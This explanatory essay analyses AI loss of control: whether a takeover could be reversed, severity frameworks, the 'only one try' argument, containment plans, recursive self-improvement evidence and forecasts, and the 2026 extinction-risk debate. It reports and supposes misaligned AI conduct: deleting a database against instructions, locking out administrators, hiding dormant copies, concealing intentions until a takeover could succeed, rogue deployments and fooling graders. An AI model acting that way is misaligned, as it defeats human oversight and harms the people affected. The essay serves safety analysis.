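A takeover that people later undid would be a disaster, but it wouldn't permanently destroy humanity's potential. The case for a permanent catastrophe therefore also depends on the premise that people could never regain control. According to Amadori and colleagues, those who expect extinction or permanent disempowerment do so because they think a superintelligence would be too powerful for anyone to bring back under control.

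### Impossible, costly or not yet

People use the word "irreversible" for three different situations:

- Regaining control is *impossible*, because nobody has any means of doing it.
- Regaining control is *extremely costly*, but people could do it if they were willing to pay the price, such as shutting down a country's power grid.
- People *have not yet* regained control, and nobody knows whether they will.

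Sienicki and Sienicki argue that failure to recover by some date never proves that a loss of control is permanent. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why every realistic means of recovery would stay out of reach. Germany conquered France in June 1940, and two years later there was little sign of liberation, but Allied troops reached Paris in August 1944. France had allies abroad, however, whereas the survivors of an AI takeover would have to rely on whatever the AI had left them.

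Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that preparation can make it possible, though extremely costly, to regain control in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. For example, if engineers fit power stations with physical switches that only people can operate, a government might be able to stop an AI that it otherwise couldn't.

### Apollo's three degrees

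In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, classify incidents by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an incident affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by preventing the AI from doing more damage and by halting the damage already under way. It doesn't cover how hard the damage is to repair.

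They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm, but people can easily contain it. For example, an AI coding system deleted a company's database after a user had told it not to change anything.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from RAND, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, although the AI resists.
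- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be. Human extinction is the main example.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate their economic cost. Eight of those were bounded losses of control, and the other four were strict losses of control that ended in extinction. These counts don't measure how likely each outcome is, because they depend on which scenarios writers have described in detail.

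The group converts each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

Extinction, at an estimated $550 trillion, scores 100. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The $1.4 billion figure comes from a US government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation.

Stix and colleagues use the same score for severity and persistence, because few scenarios include enough detail to estimate persistence separately. Every scenario therefore lies on a diagonal line, so the graph can't show an event that is mild but permanent or severe but brief. The graph also leaves out permanent disempowerment, which could happen while the economy grows. The three labels are useful, but the graph isn't evidence that the worst losses of control would last the longest.

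### When the definition settles the matter

Official definitions differ on whether a loss of control has to be lasting. The European Union's Code of Practice and a 2025 bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal could both cover an incident that people quickly ended. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code is meant to include trivial cases, because it lists loss of control among risks that could significantly affect the whole European market.

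The first *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, define loss of control to include only cases with no clear way to regain it. The second safety report also includes cases where regaining control is extremely costly.

If a writer defines loss of control as irreversible, the claim that it can't be reversed is true by definition and isn't evidence about whether people could regain control of an AI. In the same way, the fact that every fatal fall kills someone doesn't show that most falls are fatal.

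Switching between definitions of "loss of control" can also inflate a forecast. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI will at some point operate outside human control, and people would fail to regain control in a third of those cases. The chance of permanent loss is then 10%. Someone who counted temporary losses to get the 30%, then treated them all as permanent, would give a figure three times too high.

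### What could prevent recovery

To avoid this circularity, advocates of the confident view have to explain what would stop people from regaining control. They and other writers describe four main obstacles.

**Deaths.** If everyone died, nobody would be left to recover. A smaller death toll could also prevent recovery if the survivors couldn't organise themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society may keep its equipment and expertise but lose the communications and institutions it needs to use them. Failures can also reinforce each other. When communications fail, repair crews work more slowly, which keeps communications down for longer.

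Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could hide dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and restart them once people restored power and networks. He therefore argues that people should first cut the AI off from what it needs to operate, then remove it completely before turning anything back on. They might never be sure that they had found every copy.

An AI's escape alone would not make the loss of control permanent. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, warns in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a misaligned superintelligence could spread across the internet like a virus, after which nobody could unplug it. He notes that Timothy B. Lee, a sceptic about catastrophic AI risk, also expects an AI to escape and spread this way at some point. Lee thinks it could do significant damage but doubts that it could cause extinction.

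**Dependence.** If people came to rely on AI as heavily as Christiano describes, they might still have an off switch but be unable to use it without killing many of the people it was meant to save, so perhaps no government would dare to use it. Stix and colleagues add that people may not be able to tell when they have lost control, so they might not realise that emergency measures were needed.

**Lock-in.** Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human regimes change because leaders die, their successors disagree about what the founders wanted, and rebels sometimes win. An AI doesn't age, and it could store an exact record of its goals, consult that record when a new problem arose, and restore an earlier version of any system whose goals had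 changed. If it had no rival of similar strength, it would be hard to overthrow.

Digital records are easy to protect from accidents. Suppose an AI keeps several copies of its goals, each with an independent 1% chance of damage every year, and once a year corrects them all to match the majority. With five copies, accidents would damage a majority about once in 100,000 years. With 21 copies, the chance that this happens at least once in a million years is about 3 in 100 billion. These figures hold only if the copies don't share a fault and nobody changes them on purpose.

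Even with exact records, the AI would have to make sure that any more capable successor it built shared its goals, which is a version of the problem its developers had failed to solve. However, humans could be permanently disempowered even if the AIs' goals changed over time, just as a royal dynasty can change its policies many times over the centuries without giving up power.

These obstacles have different kinds of support. People have *observed* a small-scale case of AI agents restoring something they had lost, when OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board in July 2026. Dangerous dependence on AI is *extrapolated* from how heavily societies already rely on electricity and computers. The claims that a superintelligence could lock in its power and that nobody could remove it are *argued only*.

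### The "only one try" argument

If people could never recover from losing control, the first superintelligence able to take over would have to be safe from the start. Adler quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that the central difficulty is "navigating the gap between before and after". "Before" is when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to prevent its developers from changing its goals, and "after" is when it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Developers can test their methods only in the "before" period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the "after" period.

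Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't physically reach to repair. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky gives the example of NASA's Viking 1 lander, which was designed to receive new software by radio in case something went wrong. After six years on Mars, its battery was wearing out, and in November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect it. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. By analogy, a plan to correct an AI after its release could fail because of an error in the system used to correct it.

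Testing can also miss problems that appear only in real use. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky argues that no test on Earth would have reproduced 11 months in zero gravity. NASA's engineers also understood the physics of their probe much better than AI developers understand their systems.

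Adler points out that a space agency that loses a probe can pay for another, but nobody could try again if a superintelligence killed everyone. The argument therefore assumes, rather than proves, that failure would be permanent, and shows how much harder this makes the engineering.

A project can offer many small chances to learn and still allow only one attempt at the whole. Yudkowsky gives the example of an athletic shoe company. It can redesign a bad shoe many times, but its founders get only one attempt at making that company succeed.

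### Whether gradual progress would help

Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book dwells on accidents and never mentions the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. This is a good reason to doubt that a first attempt is almost certain to fail, but it is less reassuring about the size of the risk. A 5% failure rate would be an excellent record for a space agency's probes but far too high a chance of killing everyone.

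Barak, an AI alignment researcher, also doubts that there will be one moment when everything changes. He expects a long series of models, each a little more capable and trusted with a little more than the last. Early models might do an intern's work, and later ones might manage teams of other AI systems. If the models were misaligned, he would expect larger and larger failures along the way. Humanity might still ignore these failures, but it would then have missed many chances to fix the problem.

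Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, similarly argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can strengthen their safeguards step by step as their models improve.

Josh Clymer proposes a way to use these small steps in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. He argues that people only need to align AI systems roughly as capable as themselves. Those systems could then align slightly more capable successors, and so on, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. Clymer imagines 10,000 copies of trustworthy human-level researchers working at ten times human speed, who could do more alignment research in months than people have done so far.

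The first systems wouldn't have to be fully trustworthy. Developers might start with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take a person a year, and use it to build one that does so on two-year tasks. The older system could test the new one on questions with known answers, for example by having it forecast past events without access to their outcomes.

Readers of Clymer's essay objected that someone has to check the alignment research. People can see whether a program runs, but they may be unable to tell whether a proposed change makes an AI safer or helps it evade oversight. One reader recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the people grading it couldn't tell the difference. An AI might likewise produce safety arguments that seem convincing only because people can't detect the flaws.

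Whether the plan works depends on whether small errors in the first system's goals shrink or grow as each generation trains the next. After ten generations, about 11% of the original error will be left if each generation removes a fifth of what remains, but the error will be about six times its original size if each generation makes it a fifth larger. Clymer thinks it is plausible that errors would shrink, and expects good instruction-following to lead to better instruction-following. Nobody has measured whether errors would shrink or grow in systems far more capable than today's.

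### What warning incidents can teach

In a comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky replied to Barak that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between the stage when people can observe failures and learn from them and the stage when "failure kills the observer". He argued that however small the steps, at some point an AI would be able to take over for the first time.

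Paul Christiano agrees that there would be a first critical try. But in a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he says that people can learn something about alignment before it. Yudkowsky could accept this and still argue that they wouldn't learn enough.

Suppose an AI could have ten kinds of dangerous flaw. Eight cause visible failures in weaker systems, and developers learn from those failures and fix all eight. The other two affect behaviour only when a takeover would succeed, so they remain, and either could still cause a catastrophe.

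Barak doubts that flaws would stay hidden for so long. An AI would have to want to take over, reveal nothing, and wait for a model several generations later to act. He thinks an AI that tended to pursue hidden goals would show it in smaller misdeeds well before it could kill everyone. One of his critics replied that a capable AI would be foolish to give itself away early, so the systems people catch may not be the ones they most need to worry about.

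Another participant pointed out that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might still attempt a takeover if it expected a more powerful system to replace it. A failed attempt would give people a clear warning. If no AI made an attempt, people couldn't tell whether their systems were safe or waiting for a better chance.

Warnings also help only if people respond well to them. OpenAI changed how it trained its models after the Hugging Face incident in 2026, so developers do sometimes learn from failures. One critic of Barak's view wanted a stricter standard that would require developers to almost eliminate failures in current models, such as lying in their written reasoning or deleting whole codebases, before building stronger ones. Another critic warned that researchers with such a target would treat any fall in the failure rate as progress.

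### Whether people could contain a failure

The "only one try" argument would be weaker if people could reliably stop an AI after it had escaped their control. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental losses of control, such as when many AI systems interact too quickly for people to intervene, from those in which an AI deliberately resists. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like the ones that halt trading on stock exchanges. An AI that was resisting would adapt to each countermeasure, so people would need increasingly drastic steps, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and data centres. In the worst cases, they would cut off electricity and industrial production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

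Governments would be more willing to take such steps if people could live through them. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends more resilient supplies of food, medicine and power. He also thinks strong defences might deter an AI from attempting a takeover.

He thinks people wouldn't have to outsmart a superintelligence if their defences relied on physical and mathematical limits it couldn't get around. A computer stops without electricity, whatever its goals, so engineers can learn a lot about an emergency power cut by testing it on weaker systems. These results probably carry over to a superintelligence better than results from tests of goals do.

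Adler raises the main difficulty with such plans, which is that a scheme to detect misalignment and shut the AI down in time would have to work on the first try that mattered. He feels that some such scheme should be able to make AI safer, but he wouldn't want to bet everyone's life on it. Gruetzemacher's framework also leaves out detection. A physical switch can't help if nobody notices the problem, or if the AI persuades the people in charge of the switch not to use it.

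Containment could turn some fatal failures into ones that people survive and learn from. But this is most likely for an AI that isn't far beyond human ability, and people would have to prepare the containment in advance.

### Recovery and slow disempowerment in one formula

Sienicki and Sienicki combine these possibilities in an equation:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

C is an acute, civilisation-scale catastrophe, and E is a permanent loss, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three after C. The last term covers permanent losses that happen without an acute catastrophe, such as slow disempowerment.

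The equation holds for any numbers, because it only divides permanent losses into those that involve a catastrophe and those that don't. The figures in the table are invented.

| Assumption | P(C) | Q | P(E without C) | P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 60% | 5% | 13% |
| People recover more often | 20% | 80% | 5% | 9% |
| Catastrophes are half as likely | 10% | 60% | 5% | 9% |
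| People never recover | 20% | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| People always recover | 20% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Catastrophes are half as likely, but people depend more on AI | 10% | 60% | 12% | 16% |

In this example, better recovery reduces the risk as much as halving the chance of a catastrophe. But even perfect recovery leaves the 5% risk of slow disempowerment. In the last row, there are fewer acute disasters, but the total risk rises because relying on AI makes slow disempowerment more likely.

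Survival alone isn't enough for a high Q. Suppose that after a catastrophe people have a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, an 80% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 70% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. If these outcomes are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is about 50%. Otherwise, it could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how they overlap.

Q also depends on how people define C. Q could be fairly high if C includes every disaster in which an AI escapes control and does enormous damage, but it is zero by definition if C means a takeover that nobody could ever undo.

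Q can fall even when permanent losses become less common. With the figures in the first row, 20 of every 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and people recover in 12 of them. Suppose a new safety rule prevents eight of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the permanent ones. Eleven catastrophes remain, and people recover from four, so Q falls from 60% to 36%, even though the number of permanent losses that follow a catastrophe falls from eight to seven. But people would have fewer recoverable disasters to learn from.

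## When it could happen and how fast

How much people learn from one failure before the next depends partly on how much time they have. Three questions about timing are easy to confuse: when superintelligence arrives, how long takeoff lasts, and when people could lose control. Superintelligence might not arrive until 2060, a few weeks after human-level AI, or it might arrive in the 2030s after a decade of steady progress. People could lose control before superintelligence exists, if they come to depend on weaker systems, or long afterwards, if an AI waits until it can maintain its own power supply.

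### How much AI research AI already does

The earliest forecasts assume that AI will take over most of the work of improving AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgment, and that seemingly finished work can need a lot of human correction.

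METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 measuring how much AI was speeding up research there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the increase. On that guess, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI.

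These numbers are uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

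Estimates based on activity are much higher than those based on results. Anthropic's employees said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. A company whose researchers each produce twice as much may not progress twice as fast, because they share the same computers and may have to wait for each other's results.

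In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a steep acceleration in the company's progress in 2026, but attributes most of it to long-term investments in research and computing and only a smaller part to automation. AI has therefore been observed speeding up AI research, but it isn't clear by how much.

### Choosing which experiments to run

AI that only wrote code faster would still depend on people to decide what to try. Researchers call the ability to pick promising experiments "research taste". A model with good research taste would produce more useful results with the same computing power, because it would run fewer experiments that lead nowhere.

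Models did worse than people when Anthropic tested their judgment about safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The Fable 5 model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for guessing.

Complete research projects are even harder for AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes an early test in which agents carried out open-ended AI research and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks.

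### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known chart ranks models by the length of software task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The length doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then doubled twice in the next six months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the newest models. That interval would fit a doubling time anywhere from six weeks to eight months.

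In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours on a measure of how long a task AI can complete. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this figure is for a 50% success rate and covers only software tasks. At an 80% success rate, the same model managed about 4 hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

Naam compares such results with data from inside AI companies. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, with OpenAI's figure adjusted for unclear or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. One reason for the gap is that METR's tasks have automatic scoring and clear goals, which real work often lacks. Another is that METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might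 finish up to ten times faster.

If task lengths keep doubling every four to seven months, the rate the UN panel found, a 33-fold overestimate means a delay of about 20 to 35 months. Naam thinks the delay will be longer, because the task lengths measured inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

### Forecasts and their revisions

The most widely discussed dated forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. In one of the scenario's endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

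The authors have since postponed their predicted dates. In January 2026 the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg reported, in *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. The revised forecast gave no date for human extinction. Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the team's estimates were already later than 2027 when they published it. Naam wrote in November that the project's recent updates still pointed to a singularity fairly soon.

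By then, observers disagreed about whether reality was ahead of the original scenario or behind it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's findings as several months ahead, and said that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam thought progress was far behind. Mowshowitz looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving, while Naam looked at how long a task AI could do reliably in real work. Forecasters have also underestimated progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

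OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company met its earlier goal of building an automated "research intern" on schedule in September. An automated researcher would not necessarily be superintelligent, so the 2028 target gives little indication of when superintelligence would arrive unless takeoff quickly followed.

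Pachocki gives a reason to expect AI to gain abilities unexpectedly. OpenAI measures how well its models predict text they haven't seen using log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When a model reached about 0.76, it began to solve one open mathematical problem after another. Pachocki thinks a similarly sudden run of advances in how to train AI is conceivable "as soon as 2027". A company can therefore know its score quite precisely without knowing what its next model will be able to do. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

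### Why takeoff could be fast

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the feedback argument. If AI does a large share of AI research, the next model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the research, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round leaves people less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one.

Whether this produces a fast takeoff depends on how much each generation shortens the time needed to build the next. The table uses invented figures and starts with a generation that takes 12 months to build.

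| Assumption | Time to build ten generations | Time to build the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't speed up the work | 10 years | 12 months |
| Each generation takes 30% less time than the last | 3.2 years | 2 weeks |
| The same, but 4 of the 12 months can't be shortened | 5.5 years | 4 months |
| Each generation takes 10% longer, because improvements get harder to find | 16 years | 28 months |

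In the second row, the total would never exceed 40 months, however many generations developers built. People call this an intelligence explosion. In the third row, progress still speeds up, but each generation takes at least four months. The early data could look much the same in both cases, because the second generation would take 8.4 months in the second row and 9.6 in the third. We therefore can't tell from METR's finding that progress has doubled which case we are in.

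The table also leaves out how much each generation improves on the last. Two large improvements might add up to superintelligence even if ten small ones would not. The prediction that takeoff would last a few years is an *extrapolation* from measured acceleration, while the prediction that it would take days or weeks is *argued only*.

### Computing power, experiments and institutions

Computing power is the most obvious limit on a fast takeoff. Researchers need it to run experiments and train each new model, and companies can't expand their data centres quickly. AI could ease this limit by choosing better experiments or finding ways to train models with less computing power. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speed-up, so some gains don't require compute to grow faster. But large experiments would still take time, and small ones don't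 always show what will work in a large model.

Work that AI can't do is another limit. Help Net Security's summary of OpenAI's data notes that as agents take over coding, the remaining tasks take up a larger share of researchers' time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents were cheaper than people for small improvements, but even the best one lost that advantage once the budget passed about $3,300. More capable models have come out since, so that threshold may already have changed.

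According to Infobae, METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Institutions can also slow development on purpose. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it improved security and monitoring. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar call in September, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes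 that METR was still measuring how much Anthropic's development was speeding up when Amodei made his appeal.

### The case that people and organisations set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues agree that advanced AI will transform society, and they expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than technical progress will.

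Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, but they would still reach patients slowly, because regulation and safety risks make clinical trials take years. The researchers also ask whether simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. In their view, bottlenecks can change only if people change them, which takes time.

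Kapoor and colleagues criticise two other positions. The first is that superintelligence would be powerful enough to overcome every bottleneck. Many AI executives hold this view, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing the growth of AI's abilities. The second is that existing professions and rules are fixed and technology must fit them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but think that preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks benefits such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

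They see institutions as an important source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't want to rely on alignment or on keeping models out of the wrong hands. They favour a broad range of defences and think the most neglected is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt the usual forecasts of recursive self-improvement. Most tests of it use tasks with answers that are easy to verify, where AI has improved fastest. If open-ended research remains much harder for AI, the pace of progress inside AI companies will also continue to depend on people. They take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended research.

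Their argument is strongest for the slower routes to losing control. Gradual disempowerment and piecemeal takeover both require companies and governments to hand over a lot of work to AI, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that better test results won't be enough to persuade most companies to do so. Their argument is weaker for a sudden takeover, which could begin inside an AI company before the rest of society adopts the system. AI companies adopt their own models unusually fast. By October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

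Even a sudden takeover would face some of the same obstacles, since an AI would need factories, power and perhaps human help. Critics of Kapoor and colleagues would answer that regulators can delay a drug because companies obey them, whereas a superintelligence trying to take control would not wait for permission.

### How soon control could be lost

Small failures of control, such as agents acting without oversight, could come well before superintelligence. In the spring of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing. Such a deployment wouldn't be a loss of control by the safety report's definition if people could find and stop it with reasonable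 effort.

A model inside a company could get a chance to use a dangerous ability especially soon after gaining it. Three of the models METR studied at Anthropic had finished training between July and October, and the company had not released them. Employees can use such models to build successor models before anyone outside the company knows the originals exist, so delaying public release provides less protection in this case.

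For a lasting loss of control, the interval depends on what the AI still needs. An AI that could do everything through computers might act within days, but one that had to build factories or wait for experiments might need years, and would have to stay hidden or hold off opposition throughout. There are no close precedents for estimating this interval, so any figure is *argued only*.

### Whether the outcome depends on the timing

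MIRI's researchers are unsure when superintelligence will arrive but consider the outcome clear. Uncertainty about the arrival date alone does not contradict this view, because if present methods lead to catastrophe, a superintelligence built with them in 2045 would be about as dangerous as one built in 2028. A later date would still help by giving researchers more time to replace those methods and governments more time to stop their use.

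The length of takeoff is more important. In the comments on MIRI's *The Problem*, critics objected to the essay's statement that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. Chess is a counterexample, since programs were playing full games by the late 1950s but didn't beat the world champion in a match until 1997. A defender of the essay conceded that the wording was exaggerated and suggested that people usually can no longer compete a handful of years after AI can first do a task.

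One critic replied that this weaker version makes the argument for takeover much more complicated. For several years, AI would be roughly as good as people at software, AI research and computer security, but not yet vastly better. People could study those systems, correct their flaws and use them for alignment research. The critic thought a three-year window like this would make a takeover look about a third as likely. Someone who put the risk at 90% for a very fast takeoff should then put it at 30% for a slower one, so uncertainty about the route would matter a great deal.

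The essay's defenders doubted that the window would change the conclusion. One of them thought people who rely on it are too confident about what it would look like. Yudkowsky replied with his "only one try" argument, which he thinks holds however slowly AI improves. He imagined two dozen things changing between the last harmless systems and the first ones able to take over. Even if people saw signs of half of them in advance and guessed half of the rest, six would still surprise them.

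The critic agreed that the two situations would differ but denied that this alone shows that safety methods would probably fail. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Only differences that affect the method matter, and the critic accepted that an AI deliberately hiding its intentions would be a serious one.

If MIRI is right, each large increase in ability before superintelligence should bring serious failures that earlier fixes didn't prevent. If the critics are right, thoroughly tested fixes should usually keep working in models trained with somewhat more computing power, and new kinds of failure should become rarer. The 2026 incidents fit the critics' expectation that misaligned systems would fail visibly before they could take over. But OpenAI restarted its evaluations after its staff had noticed some of the warning signs, so it is also doubtful how well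 people would use a longer warning period.

The length of takeoff may matter less than whether safety research speeds up as much as the research that leads to superintelligence. Suppose that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take ten years of research at the old pace, and AI makes that research ten times faster, so takeoff lasts one year. Researchers would still do ten years' worth of alignment research in that year if AI made it ten times faster too, but only four years' worth if AI made it four times faster. In both cases, a law that takes three years to pass would come after takeoff had ended.

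Pachocki expects AI to contribute a lot to alignment and monitoring, but thinks progress in these areas is unlikely to be fast enough to make the maximum possible acceleration safe. The models' scores in Anthropic's test of judgment about safety research are limited evidence for the same view. He therefore proposes that developers agree on limits, measured partly by perplexity, that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This would tie the speed of takeoff to progress in safety, but it would work only if developers kept to the agreement under competitive pressure and could tell when they had met the safety condition.

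## How probable people judge the outcome, and why they differ

Calls to slow AI development reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation brought estimates of the chance of human extinction into the news. Those estimates range from far below 1% to about 98%. They differ partly because people are answering different questions and partly because they disagree about the premises.

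### The debate of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reproduces his posts on X, in which he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. About 100 million people saw the posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

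Evan Hubinger, who still works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He considers the risk from current chatbots low but worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

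Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. It also reports that Jensen Huang admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, and that China dismissed American executives' concerns as fearmongering. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the companies' calls for a slower pace would do nothing about the threat.

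Others suspected the industry's motives. The science writer Philip Ball calls human extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed (*We’re all going to die, but not from AI*). But Coxon had little to gain from such a story. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what it might do under more pressure. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what some people inside these companies believe, but it added few new facts about the risk.

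Newspapers soon combined the two men's statements. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes a forecast of more than 10% by 2030 to one Anthropic researcher, using Hubinger's probability and Coxon's date. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports Hubinger's words correctly, but the summary above the article changes "within the next decade" to "this decade". A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be only about 4% over the first four.

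### What each number measures

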